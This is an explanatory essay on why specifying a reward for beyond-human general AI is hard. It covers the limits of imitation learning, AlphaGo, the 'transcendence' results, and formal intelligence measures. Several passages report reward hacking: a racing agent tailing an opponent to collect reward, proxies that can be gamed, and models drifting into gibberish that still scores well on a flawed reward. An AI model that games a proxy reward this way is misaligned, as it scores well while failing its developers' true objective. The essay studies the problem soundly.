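# Specifying a reward for general intelligence beyond human level

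## Background: from imitating people to rewarding results

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, trains a system to make that number as large as possible. The rule for a board game is short because it only has to record who won. There is no agreed way to write the rule for a system meant to do almost any intellectual task better than people. The specification problem is the problem of writing or otherwise obtaining a reward function that gives the highest scores to the outcomes its designers want.

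For some years, developers of general AI systems could largely put off specifying a reward. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn most of what they know by imitating text that people wrote. The text serves as the standard, so no one has to define a good result. Imitation is no longer enough when a developer wants results better than any in the data.

### Learning to predict what people write

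Imitation training teaches a model to reproduce the choices found in human data. For a language model, the choice is the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). The essay *How did large language models get that way* contrasts this with the older, expensive practice of labelling examples by hand. Next-word prediction needs only a huge amount of text, because the text itself contains the right answer at every position. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word based on the words so far. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the word the writer chose more probable.

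The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of T words, x₁ to x_T, and a model with parameters θ, it is

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every position t in the text. In words: take the probability that the model gave to each word that really came next, take its logarithm, average over the text and change the sign. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the actual word a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 at that position, and one that gave it a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of about 4.6. Researchers often report the exponential of the average loss, the perplexity, which a lecturer for MIT OpenCourseWare describes as just a measure of the quality of a model's predictions.

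This loss is lowest when the model's probability for each word matches how often people choose that word in that context. If seven in ten writers finish a sentence with a popular mistake, the best possible predictor gives that mistake a probability of 0.7. The formula has no term for whether the text is true or served its purpose.

### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning needs no examples to copy. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) takes its basic terms from the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. An agent in some state takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network in current systems. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is an average because both the agent's choices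 and the world's response may be partly random. In a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next word, and the reward may come only once, when the answer is complete.

An agent can learn from a number alone. It acts many times, and training raises the probability of the actions in runs that ended with a high return and lowers the probability of those in runs that ended with a low one. Nobody shows the agent a better action, so it has to find one by trying. It can therefore find actions that no person has ever taken, but it will also learn whatever raises the return, intended or not.

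*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) examines the "reward hypothesis" of Sutton and Michael Littman, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of some reward. Even if the hypothesis is true, it implies only that a suitable reward exists and doesn't help a designer find it. Mathewson therefore separates the familiar technical problem of maximising a given reward efficiently from the question of where the reward comes from. In every environment that Mathewson knew of, it came from human judgement.

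Developers of language models now use both methods. They first train a model to imitate a huge body of text, then a smaller, more carefully prepared set of example conversations by human writers. Next they use reinforcement learning, with rewards from people's preferences between answers or from programs that check answers. Imitation comes first because an untrained model produces gibberish, and, as the blog post *Planning in LLMs* points out, human annotators could not usefully rank one string of gibberish above another.

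### The precedent of Go

Researchers who ask how a machine might surpass the people it learns from usually cite Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. AlphaGo, the program that Google DeepMind published in January 2016, began with imitation. Its engineers trained a 13-layer network on 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, where people play online, to give a high probability to the move the human player had chosen. On positions held back from training, the network picked the human's move 57 per cent of the time. Language models have the same training target, except that they predict words instead of moves.

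The second stage added a reward. A copy of the imitation network played against earlier versions of itself and received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing until the game ended. After this training, it won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original imitation network. Without looking ahead at all, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. DeepMind then used self-play games to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

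The finished AlphaGo still relied partly on human games. It chose its moves by searching through possible continuations, using one network to propose moves and the value network to help judge where they led. DeepMind used the network trained on human games to propose moves, which worked better in that role than the stronger player trained by self-play. The team guessed that people pick out a varied set of promising moves, whereas training on reward settles on the single best one.

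*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned without examples of human games. The program was given the rules and started from random moves. At each turn, a search guided by its neural network found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The network was then trained to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner, which made the next round of searches stronger. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a world champion.

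In the same paper, Silver and colleagues also trained a second network, of the same design, on the moves of human experts and compared it with the self-taught one. The human-trained network was better at predicting human professionals' moves, but the self-taught network played much better and was beating the human-trained player within the first 24 hours of training. At least some of the self-taught network's departures from human practice must therefore have been improvements.

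How far the Go precedent applies elsewhere depends on where the improvement comes from, a question a commenter on *Planning in LLMs* asks of any such scheme. In Go it comes from the game tree, the complete set of possible continuations, which a computer can explore further with more computation. That tree contains everything there is to know about Go. The reward is just as self-contained once a rule set is chosen. Rule sets for human players differ in rare endings, and Mathewson notes that DeepMind used the Tromp–Taylor rules, which let a program compute the score of any game.

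Other games needed rewards for more than winning. When OpenAI trained a system to play the team video game Dota, its researchers added up several signals from the game, weighted by how important they judged each one to be. In a trial where the reward depended only on winning or losing, the system learned about ten times more slowly and partly stalled. When Sony AI trained an agent to drive in the racing game Gran Turismo, it first rewarded progress round the track. The agent learned to follow a fast opponent, which earned reward without risking a collision, until the designers added a reward for overtaking. These were proxy rewards, measurable stand-ins for the true objective. The designers could fix them because everyone knew what winning was and could see when it didn't happen.

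### No win signal for open-ended language

Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Tesla, compared language models with AlphaGo in a 2023 talk for a general audience, *Intro to Large Language Models*. In a clip that the YouTube channel AI Explained replayed in *Q∗ – Clues to the Puzzle?*, he described AlphaGo's two stages and observed that language models had only had the first. He said the obstacle to a second stage was "a lack of reward criterion in the general case". Language covers tasks of every kind, and developers have no simple function for checking, quickly and with few resources, whether a given output is good.

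He made a weaker claim about language than about Go. He said that imitation "can't surpass human" for the Go-playing network, but said only that it would be hard to get a language model above the accuracy of human responses by training it on human responses alone. He also said that self-improvement was possible in narrow domains where a reward is available, and left open whether it was possible in general.

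Later events have supported the narrow half of the remark but left the general half unresolved. In an August 2024 post, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Karpathy wrote that it was still very difficult to find an equivalent of winning the game for open-ended problems, and asked what an objective reward for summarising an article would be. Reinforcement learning has since become central to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In a later post, also quoted by Willison, Karpathy attributed their dramatic gains in programming partly to explicit rewards that a machine can verify. Still, The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* reports his view that reward functions are unreliable and easy to game.

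### The argument in four premises

General capability means competence across the open-ended range of intellectual tasks that people take on, including those with no fixed scoring rule, such as giving advice or choosing a line of research. A program that only plays Go, even perfectly, has no general capability. A system is beyond human level at a task when its results are better than those of the best people at that task. Being faster or cheaper than a person, or better than average, is not enough.

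A related problem to specification is goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is right but the system learns a different goal. Imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching a coin, in a game where the coin is always at the right-hand end. It may learn simply to run right, which earns the same score in training, and then run past the coin when someone moves it. A better reward function would not have helped, because the reward was already correct. The argument below concerns only the reward, so even a complete answer to it would leave goal misgeneralisation unsolved.

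The argument runs as follows:

1. Imitation reaches at most about the level of the people imitated.
2. Going further needs a signal that ranks results correctly where no human example exists.
3. No such signal is known for general capability.
4. A signal that is only nearly right fails when training optimises it hard.

If all four premises hold, no method now known will train a general system well past human ability. Developers will get either roughly human performance or a high score on the wrong thing. The first two premises establish a need, the third is that no one can meet it, and the fourth is that an approximation won't be enough. If any one of them is false, a known method could still work.

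Few researchers state the first premise as flatly as Karpathy did for Go. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023), a paper on language models that teach themselves addition, calls superhuman performance "a challenging proposition" for a model trained solely on existing data. The cross-entropy loss gives some reason to believe this, since a model lowers it by matching people, errors included. But a model learns from many people at once, and the limits of each person need not apply to all of them together, so the "about" in the premise has to be read loosely.

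*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives a stronger version of the second premise than the argument needs. It posits that superhuman agents will require superhuman feedback, and warns that the level of human performance may limit rewards learned from human preferences. The premise requires only a correct ranking of results, and the skill needed to produce one will vary with the task. For example, AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player using feedback that came from counting territory, which a beginner can do.

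The third premise describes the current state of knowledge and does not prove that anything is impossible. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) identifies the lack of suitable reward functions as one obstacle to using reinforcement learning on real problems, partly because users understand their own objectives only implicitly. For example, a person may recognise a good summary but be unable to write down what makes it good.

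Developers routinely use approximate rewards instead. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* (2016) notes that imperfect but easily measured proxies often work well, though they sometimes lead to undesired or even dangerous actions. Reward hacking occurs when a system scores highly on the proxy but fails the true objective. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return on the true reward, and they show that this is a very strong condition. A hackable proxy may still be useful under light training. The fourth premise therefore depends on how much optimisation is needed to get a system past human level.

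## Whether imitation of human data stops at human level

The first premise leaves open whether imitation reaches the level of a typical person in the data or the level of the best. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) made this question precise enough to prove something about it.

### A ceiling for the perfect imitator

Zhang and colleagues call the sources of the training data experts, however good or bad they are. There are k of them. Given an input x, such as a chess position, expert i picks the output y with probability fᵢ(y | x). A reward r(x, y) scores every pick, and R(f) is the average score of anyone who picks according to f over a set of test inputs. Researchers use the reward to measure the result, but training never uses it. If f̂ is the model that imitation training produces, transcendence is the case in which

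R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

In words, the model scores higher on average than the best of the experts it learned from.

A perfect imitator cannot do this. The proof, which is Proposition 1 of the paper, assumes that every expert is equally likely to have supplied the answer to any given input. It then goes as follows:

1. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. With unlimited data and a network that can fit anything, the trained model is therefore the average of the experts: f̂(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x).
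2. Drawing an output from this average has the same effect as choosing an expert at random and letting that expert decide.
3. The model's expected score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it: R(f̂) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ).

If three players score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, a model that imitates all three perfectly scores 0.5. This result supports the premise that imitation stops at human level, but it sets a stricter limit, because the model only matches the average expert and equals the best only when all of them are equally good. A bigger network would not help, since the proof already assumes perfect imitation.

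The proof doesn't always apply, because it assumes that the model samples its outputs at exactly the probabilities it has learned, and users often run language models differently.

### How a vote can beat the voters

Temperature, written τ, is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its likelier outputs. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. If the model gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability of the most likely move rises to about 0.66 at τ = 0.5 and above 0.99 at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely output approaches one. Since the learned probabilities are an average over the experts, this is the output that the experts as a group choose most often, so using a low temperature is like taking a vote among them.

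Suppose three chess players face the same position. Each finds the best move half the time and otherwise makes one particular blunder that the other two never make. The averaged model gives the best move a probability of 1/2 and each of the three blunders 1/6. At τ = 1 it is right half the time, like each player, but as τ approaches 0 its probability of choosing the best move approaches 1.

Suppose a position contains a trap, and each player finds the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise falls for the same tempting capture. The average gives the capture a probability of 0.6, so at low temperature the model always plays it and does worse than any of the players it learned from. Similarly, a mistake that seven in ten writers make becomes one that the model makes every time at low temperature.

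Zhang and colleagues prove that transcendence occurs at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if the most probable output scores better on average than the best expert. This can happen even with a single expert. If a player usually makes the best move and otherwise picks at random, the player's most probable move is always the best one. A model trained on that player's games could therefore beat the player, provided the errors really are random.

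### The chess experiment

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained networks similar to language models, called ChessFormers, on human games from the website Lichess. Each network had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in a game's written record. Its input did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The full dataset held about a billion games, but each model trained only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings.

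At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, though elsewhere the paper puts the 1000 model nearer 1450. Under the usual rating formula, a player 500 points stronger can expect about 95 per cent of the points, so the 1000 model played far better than the people whose games it was trained on. It did so only at low temperature, as the theory predicts.

The gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the 1000 model's chance of winning by about two percentage points for the average move, but by more than five in some positions. This is consistent with weak players playing reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, with different players blundering in different positions.

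The model capped at 1500 did not exceed the level of the players in its data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy 1500 player, but a 1500 player does not resemble a noisy 2000 player. In support, they measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions and found less variety at each higher cap. The measure leaves out most of the middle game, because nearly every position there occurs only once in the data, so the explanation is plausible but not fully tested. If it is right, voting can improve on weak players only until the remaining mistakes are ones they share.

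A rating of 1500 is ordinary amateur strength, so the experiment gives little evidence of what a vote among grandmasters would produce. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. They also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, but they did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

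### Finding the right expert, and joining what several know

Voting works only when errors differ, and on most subjects laypeople share their misconceptions. A model can still do better than any one source if the people who understand a subject are also the ones who write about it. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill selection and distinguishes it from the skill denoising of the chess models. Skill selection violates the proof's other assumption, that every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question.

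Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly in their own field and 10 per cent in the other's. On a test drawn equally from both fields, each scores 50 per cent. Suppose also that lawyers write 90 per cent of the text about law and cryptographers write 90 per cent of the text about cryptography, with the other group writing the rest. A perfect imitator of this text then answers a question in either field correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so its expected score is higher than either person's without any change to the sampling temperature.

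For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that transcendence of this sort requires

E[(rₓ(f_a) − rₓ(f_b)) (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

Here rₓ(f_a) is expert a's expected score on question x, g(a | x) is the probability that a text about x came from a, and E is the average over the test questions. The condition requires that, on average, people who are better at a question also write more about it. If the people who know least about a question write the most about it, imitation will favour their answers.

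Abreu and colleagues tested both effects on a small language model, using facts about fictional people and places that the model could not already know. In the denoising test, 100 simulated experts were each right about only a fifth of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. The model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at zero temperature, but stayed near the experts' level at a temperature of one. In the selection test, a model trained on experts who each knew as little as 1 per cent of the facts could reach near-perfect accuracy, if there were enough experts and they kept mostly to their own subjects.

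The hardest case is a question that no expert can answer alone. For example, one person may know which country an inventor was born in and another may know that country's capital, and the question asks for the capital of the country where the inventor was born. Abreu and colleagues call success on such questions skill generalisation. They trained a model with a billion parameters on single facts from many specialists, plus 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within one specialist's knowledge. On two-step questions that crossed between specialists, the model scored 34 per cent. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, scored 20 per cent. Varying the wording of the training text raised the model's score to 37 per cent.

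Accuracy rose above 60 per cent when the model wrote out the intermediate step before answering. The model knew the individual facts almost perfectly throughout, so it lacked only the ability to combine them. Writing out the intermediate step splits the problem into two ordinary questions, each of which some expert represented in the data could answer.

Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not capture skill discovery, which means acquiring an ability that none of the sources had even in part. This omission matters more to the argument about reward than anything in the taxonomy, because developers who hope for new mathematics or better research strategies want results that require more than combining existing facts.

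### Predicting text that nobody could have predicted

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, gives another argument against a human-level ceiling. He argues that language models are trained to predict people, which can be much harder than being one of them. Suppose someone chooses two large prime numbers, multiplies them, and writes down the product followed by the two primes. Writing this line is easy, but predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it, and no fast general method for doing that on ordinary computers is known. Scientific papers and news stories pose similar problems because they report results their writers could not have foreseen.

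He also uses human error as an example. An actress who can predict exactly which mistakes a man will make, and then perform them on stage, need not be as prone to error as the man. On his view, nothing in the task of prediction prevents a predictor from improving further once it is as intelligent as the author it predicts.

Critics who accept that conclusion still reject part of the reasoning. The difficulty of a task does not show what training on it will produce. Predicting lottery numbers would pay very well, but people have not learned to do it. A network has limited computation, and training directs it to where it reduces the loss most for the computation used. The network may therefore not learn to predict someone's random slips. The most efficient way to predict a systematic mistake may be to reproduce the reasoning that leads to it, which is close to imitation. Yudkowsky does not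 expect present models to factor large numbers either. His example refutes the claim that prediction must stop at human intelligence, but it does not show how far any real model will go.

The proof that a perfect imitator never beats its best expert still allows an imitator to surpass the people who wrote its training data, because the proof treats an expert as a source of outputs for given inputs. Someone who starts with a list of primes and multiplies them can supply the right factors every time the product appears. That person counts as a perfect factoriser, even if they could not find the factors from the product alone. Text written with hindsight therefore raises the limit on an imitator's performance above what the writers could have done in advance. Records of games between chess programs, which people have posted online in large numbers, also raise the limit above human level, because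 the programs play far better than any human.

The proof also distinguishes what a model can work out from what it outputs. To predict all writers on a subject well, a network might have to understand it better than most of them do, yet it would still reproduce their mistakes when continuing their text. Getting the better answer would then require, for example, a low temperature or a prompt that makes an expert's answer the most likely continuation.

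### Speed, breadth and longer thinking

Current chatbots can talk competently about cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky, which no one person can do. This breadth puts a system beyond human level only at tasks that need several specialties at once, and only if the best human team would struggle to combine its members' knowledge. The results on the two-step questions are a reason for some caution, because that model had all the relevant knowledge but often failed to connect it.

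Speed alone does not count as exceeding human level, but it can improve quality. A system that writes a thousand attempted proofs while a mathematician writes one has a better chance of getting one right. It then has to identify the correct proof. A program may be able to check the proofs, or the system may choose the most common answer. Some developers have also rewarded models in training for matching that answer. Choosing the best of a thousand essays or business plans, however, requires solving the whole problem of ranking them.

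Longer thinking is a more direct way to surpass the people in the data. A writer may spend days on a paragraph, but a language model has to predict each word of it in one pass through a fixed number of layers. A model that became good at this would have learned to do quickly what takes people a long time, and it could then work for longer than any person would. Models already gain from writing out intermediate steps, which is a small-scale example of this effect. How long the gain continues depends on whether the model can notice and fix its own mistakes, because a long chain of reasoning can go wrong in many places.

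### Imitating someone who is still learning

A person who thinks for a month learns new things as well as applying what they already know. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that a model trained by imitation cannot copy this learning when its weights are frozen.

Steven Byrnes has illustrated this with a thought experiment about AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that learned chess as well as Go by playing itself. Suppose researchers train AlphaZero to a chess Elo rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and stop. They then train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on snapshots of AlphaZero from every stage of its improvement. They freeze the transformer's parameters and ask it to continue the series. Would the transformer keep improving until it reached 3500, far above any human, as AlphaZero could have done with more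 training?

Byrnes is confident that a transformer imitating AlphaZero at a rating of 2500 would not go on to reach 3500 as AlphaZero does. Copying the 2500 snapshot is easy, but the transformer would also have to copy the process of improvement, in which AlphaZero plays enormous numbers of games and adjusts its parameters after them. A frozen network cannot adjust its parameters, so it would have to reproduce the effect of all those adjustments with its activations, the temporary values it computes while reading its input. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could find and run the learning algorithm itself, but his claim is about networks that anyone could build.

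Byrnes uses linear algebra as his example for human knowledge. He imagines training a language model on text from which every trace of the subject has been removed, then giving it a linear algebra textbook in its prompt. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the book, because each concept depends on earlier ones and the model must work through them all again for every word it produces. A student would take weeks to learn the material, but her brain would change as she learned. Byrnes notes that nobody has run this experiment.

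One commenter on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* objects that a model can write notes to itself. It can write the result of a long computation as a sentence, which its earliest layers can read at the next step. A model could therefore build up an understanding of matrices and then use it to explain eigenvectors to itself. Byrnes replies that such notes only make the textbook longer, and that no textbook could explain eigenvectors within a single pass to a model that has never encountered matrices. They disagree about whether any text could do that for any model, which is an empirical question. Another commenter observes that any such limitation would come from the transformer and would not affect imitation by a network with a better form of memory.

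One commenter also offered a counterexample, a network trained on another agent's learning history that appeared to outperform its teacher. Byrnes replied that the network had probably seen the teacher's later, better play, and the commenter agreed that the example did not support his claim. As a cleaner test, Byrnes suggested cutting off the training data well before the teacher stops improving and checking whether the imitator continues to improve. This would be a small version of the chess thought experiment and would take little compute.

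Other critics of the chess example propose that a language model could write out possible moves and their consequences, improve its estimates of each position, and then train on the improved estimates. Byrnes does not deny that something like this might work, but says the improvement would then come from the program that keeps changing the parameters rather than from imitation. In chess, that program would also need to know who had won. Byrnes does not claim that his argument shows language models cannot reach superintelligence.

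### Whether an imitation start is a trap

Developers follow imitation with reinforcement learning. If a reward could always take an imitation-trained model beyond human level, it would matter little whether imitation alone stops there. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) doubt that it can in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*. They argue that next-word prediction lets a model reduce its loss by exploiting surface patterns instead of learning to reason, and that this leaves it in a "local minimum", a state that no small change improves. As a precedent, they cite AlphaZero, which surpassed AlphaGo without learning from human games.

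Han and colleagues' best evidence comes from Go on a 9×9 board. They trained one program by reward alone and others by imitation of the top 100 players, in some cases followed by reward. The reward-only program won every game against pure imitation. Against imitation followed by reward, it won 66 per cent of games when the penalty for departing from the imitated play was weaker and 92 per cent when it was stricter.

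That pattern suggests that the trap comes more from the penalty than from the imitation. Han and colleagues concede that, without the penalty and with unlimited training, both routes could reach the same best play. Developers of language models use such a penalty because, without it, the model tends to drift into gibberish that still scores well on a flawed reward. This evidence suggests that bad rewards are partly responsible for the trap. A developer with a reward as reliable as the score in Go could let the model move as far from its human starting point as maximizing the reward required.

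A second experiment used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and questions about which of four vectors is at right angles to a given one. The model scored 89 per cent on test questions before any further training and 93 per cent after reinforcement learning alone. When Han and colleagues trained it on example questions and answers before reinforcement learning, it scored 80 per cent, because it had learned to answer directly instead of working through the steps. But the model that scored 93 per cent had also begun by imitating text. The experiment shows the harm of copying answers without their working, which is a narrower problem than the one in the paper's title.

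The same is true of their tests in two obscure programming languages, which set models simple tasks such as printing two letters or sorting five numbers. Most models did badly even when given the rules. OpenAI's o1, which had received extensive reinforcement learning after its imitation stage, was far better at printing and copying text in one of the languages, but still failed almost completely at sorting. The models date from 2024, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. If anything, o1's results suggest that a model can partly escape the supposed trap. Whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only brings out existing ones is a separate dispute.

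Han and colleagues propose training models by reward from the start, on artificial puzzles with a small vocabulary, and then transferring the resulting reasoning habits to language. They acknowledge that badly chosen puzzles might not transfer. The proposal also depends on tasks whose rewards someone can already specify, so it cannot by itself supply a reward for tasks that lack one.

### What is left of the two premises

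The first premise is false as a general law. The ChessFormers capped at 1000 and 1300 played better than anyone in their data, and models in the invented-world experiments outperformed the simulated experts who taught them. The premise is more plausible when the comparison is with the best people at a task, which is the standard that matters here, rather than the best people in a dataset. Voting helps when people make different mistakes, but top experts in a field probably have fewer of those left to cancel and share blind spots from the same training. Selection gives each question the answer of whoever understands it best, which is expert level by definition. Combining facts and learning from hindsight could both go beyond expert level, but no one has yet shown how far. A defensible version of the premise is that no one has shown that imitation alone can produce abilities well beyond the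 best human work across open-ended tasks. A successful run of the chess-snapshot experiment would count heavily against that claim.

The second premise, that going further needs a signal which ranks results correctly, is too strong for the gains that come from voting, where agreement among the experts replaces a ranking and nobody has to judge the answers. The premise looks sound for new skills, because methods that claim to exceed their demonstrators by a wider margin tend to rely on some ranking. For example, Zhang and colleagues mention the Decision Transformer, a model that learns from recorded runs labelled with their scores, which are effectively rewards, and can then be asked for a higher score than any it has seen.

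*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that imitates an expert while also seeking out situations the learner is uncertain about. It outperformed the expert, but the researchers list as a limitation that this was partly because the true reward in their tasks happened to favour novelty. A novelty bonus is easy to compute, but it ranks results correctly only where new results are also better, and in writing, medicine or policy most new ideas are worse than the old ones.

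## Defining general capability precisely enough to reward it

Computer scientists have defined intelligence with an equation. If an equation gives every system a number, developers could in principle train a system to raise that number. This may seem to contradict the third premise, that nobody has a signal for general capability.

### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published the best-known equation of this kind in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They surveyed psychologists' definitions and condensed them into one, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula gives an agent with policy π the score

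Υ(π) = Σᵢ 2^(−K(μᵢ)) · V(π, μᵢ)

Each μᵢ is an environment, which takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. It could be a chess opponent, a maze or a game of guessing coin tosses. The goal is part of the environment, which includes the rule for handing out rewards. The sum includes every environment whose total reward can never exceed 1 and whose behaviour, including any randomness, could be described by a computer program. V(π, μᵢ) is the total reward the agent would collect on average in μᵢ.

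K(μᵢ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a typical random string of the same length has high complexity because it has no description much shorter than itself.

The factor 2^(−K(μᵢ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of description. The sum needs some unequal weighting because the total would not be finite if infinitely many environments counted equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they see Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts, as part of intelligence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same numbers and gives 58.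 *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

Suppose the shortest description of one environment is 3 bits long and that of another is 10 bits long. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1024, so the first counts 128 times as much. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and agent B earns the reverse. These two environments add 0.9/8 + 0.1/1024 ≈ 0.113 to A's score and 0.1/8 + 0.9/1024 ≈ 0.013 to B's. A gains about eight times as much as B, even though each agent does well in one environment and poorly in the other.

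The formula rewards generality. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, would score very low, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation and acts at random a tenth of the time. The crude learner scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

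### Why nobody can train on the formula

No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ, because no program can calculate K for every input. Proving that a description is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter program, and some of those run forever without producing output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. A longer search may find a shorter description, but in general nobody can know when they have found the shortest. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) therefore call the measure only asymptotically computable and say that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

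The formula could still serve as a reward even if it can only be approximated, since developers often use approximate rewards. Legg and Hutter suggested generating random programs, treating each as an environment, and weighting an agent's results by the programs' lengths. The tester would still have to choose a language for those programs, and that choice affects how agents rank.

A programming language with a built-in command for chess can describe chess in a few characters, while another may need several pages. Such differences usually matter little for Kolmogorov complexity, because any general-purpose machine can simulate any other with a program of fixed length, so changing machines alters K by at most a constant, however long the string. In Υ, however, K is an exponent, so a seven-bit change multiplies or divides a weight by 128. Suppose a second reference machine describes the 3-bit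 environment in 10 bits and the 10-bit one in 3. The weights swap, so B now gets 0.113 and A gets 0.013, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the relative intelligence of agents can depend on the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without some restriction on the machine there is no limit to the damage. Their construction works for any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing:

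1. Take an environment that behaves normally for as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, and pays no reward ever again after the first departure from it.
2. Choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short description, so that it dominates the sum.
3. Measured on that machine, the chosen policy comes as close as one likes to the maximum score.

With a suitable machine, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy. The choice of machine can also make AIXI perform badly, because AIXI uses the weights to decide what to expect. An AIXI built on a bad machine can give so much weight to the possibility of losing all future reward that it never explores, and its score measured with an ordinary machine can then fall close to the minimum. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, it predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, while random guessing would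 get half.

One could try to ban contrived machines, for example by requiring that the machine and some standard one can each simulate the other with a short program. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. They also calculate that a bad machine can make an agent keep to a chosen policy unless it expects less than a thousandth of the possible reward, and still run the standard machine's programs with only about ten extra bits. An earlier attempt to identify a natural machine mathematically had failed. These results are about the worst case, and a tester who used an ordinary programming language would probably rank very unequal agents sensibly. But no theorem guarantees this, and developers comparing two versions of an advanced system need to detect small differences.

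The preference for simplicity causes trouble on any machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine the score. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text. Medicine, law and scientific research need far longer descriptions, so a system could overtake the best people in all three and barely raise its score. An agent that learns quickly in every simple environment may also have what it needs for complicated ones, but that is a prediction about how learning transfers, and the agent would score just as well if it were false.

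Even a computable version of Υ would not solve the specification problem. Each environment in the sum has its own reward, so a high score means that the agent is good at earning whatever reward it is given. A developer who wanted such an agent to summarise articles would still have to supply a reward for good summaries.

### Efficiency at learning something new

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI series of tests, objects to judging intelligence by skill alone. A program may play chess superbly because its engineers built in chess knowledge or because it practised on millions of games, and neither is evidence that it could learn an unfamiliar game quickly. In 2019 he proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Roughly, a system scores higher the further a task goes beyond what its training prepared it for, and lower the more built-in knowledge and practice it needed.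 These scores are averaged over a stated range of tasks. The exact measure is uncomputable because, like Υ, it relies on the lengths of shortest programs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence more simply, as the ability to learn whatever people can learn, at least as efficiently as they do.

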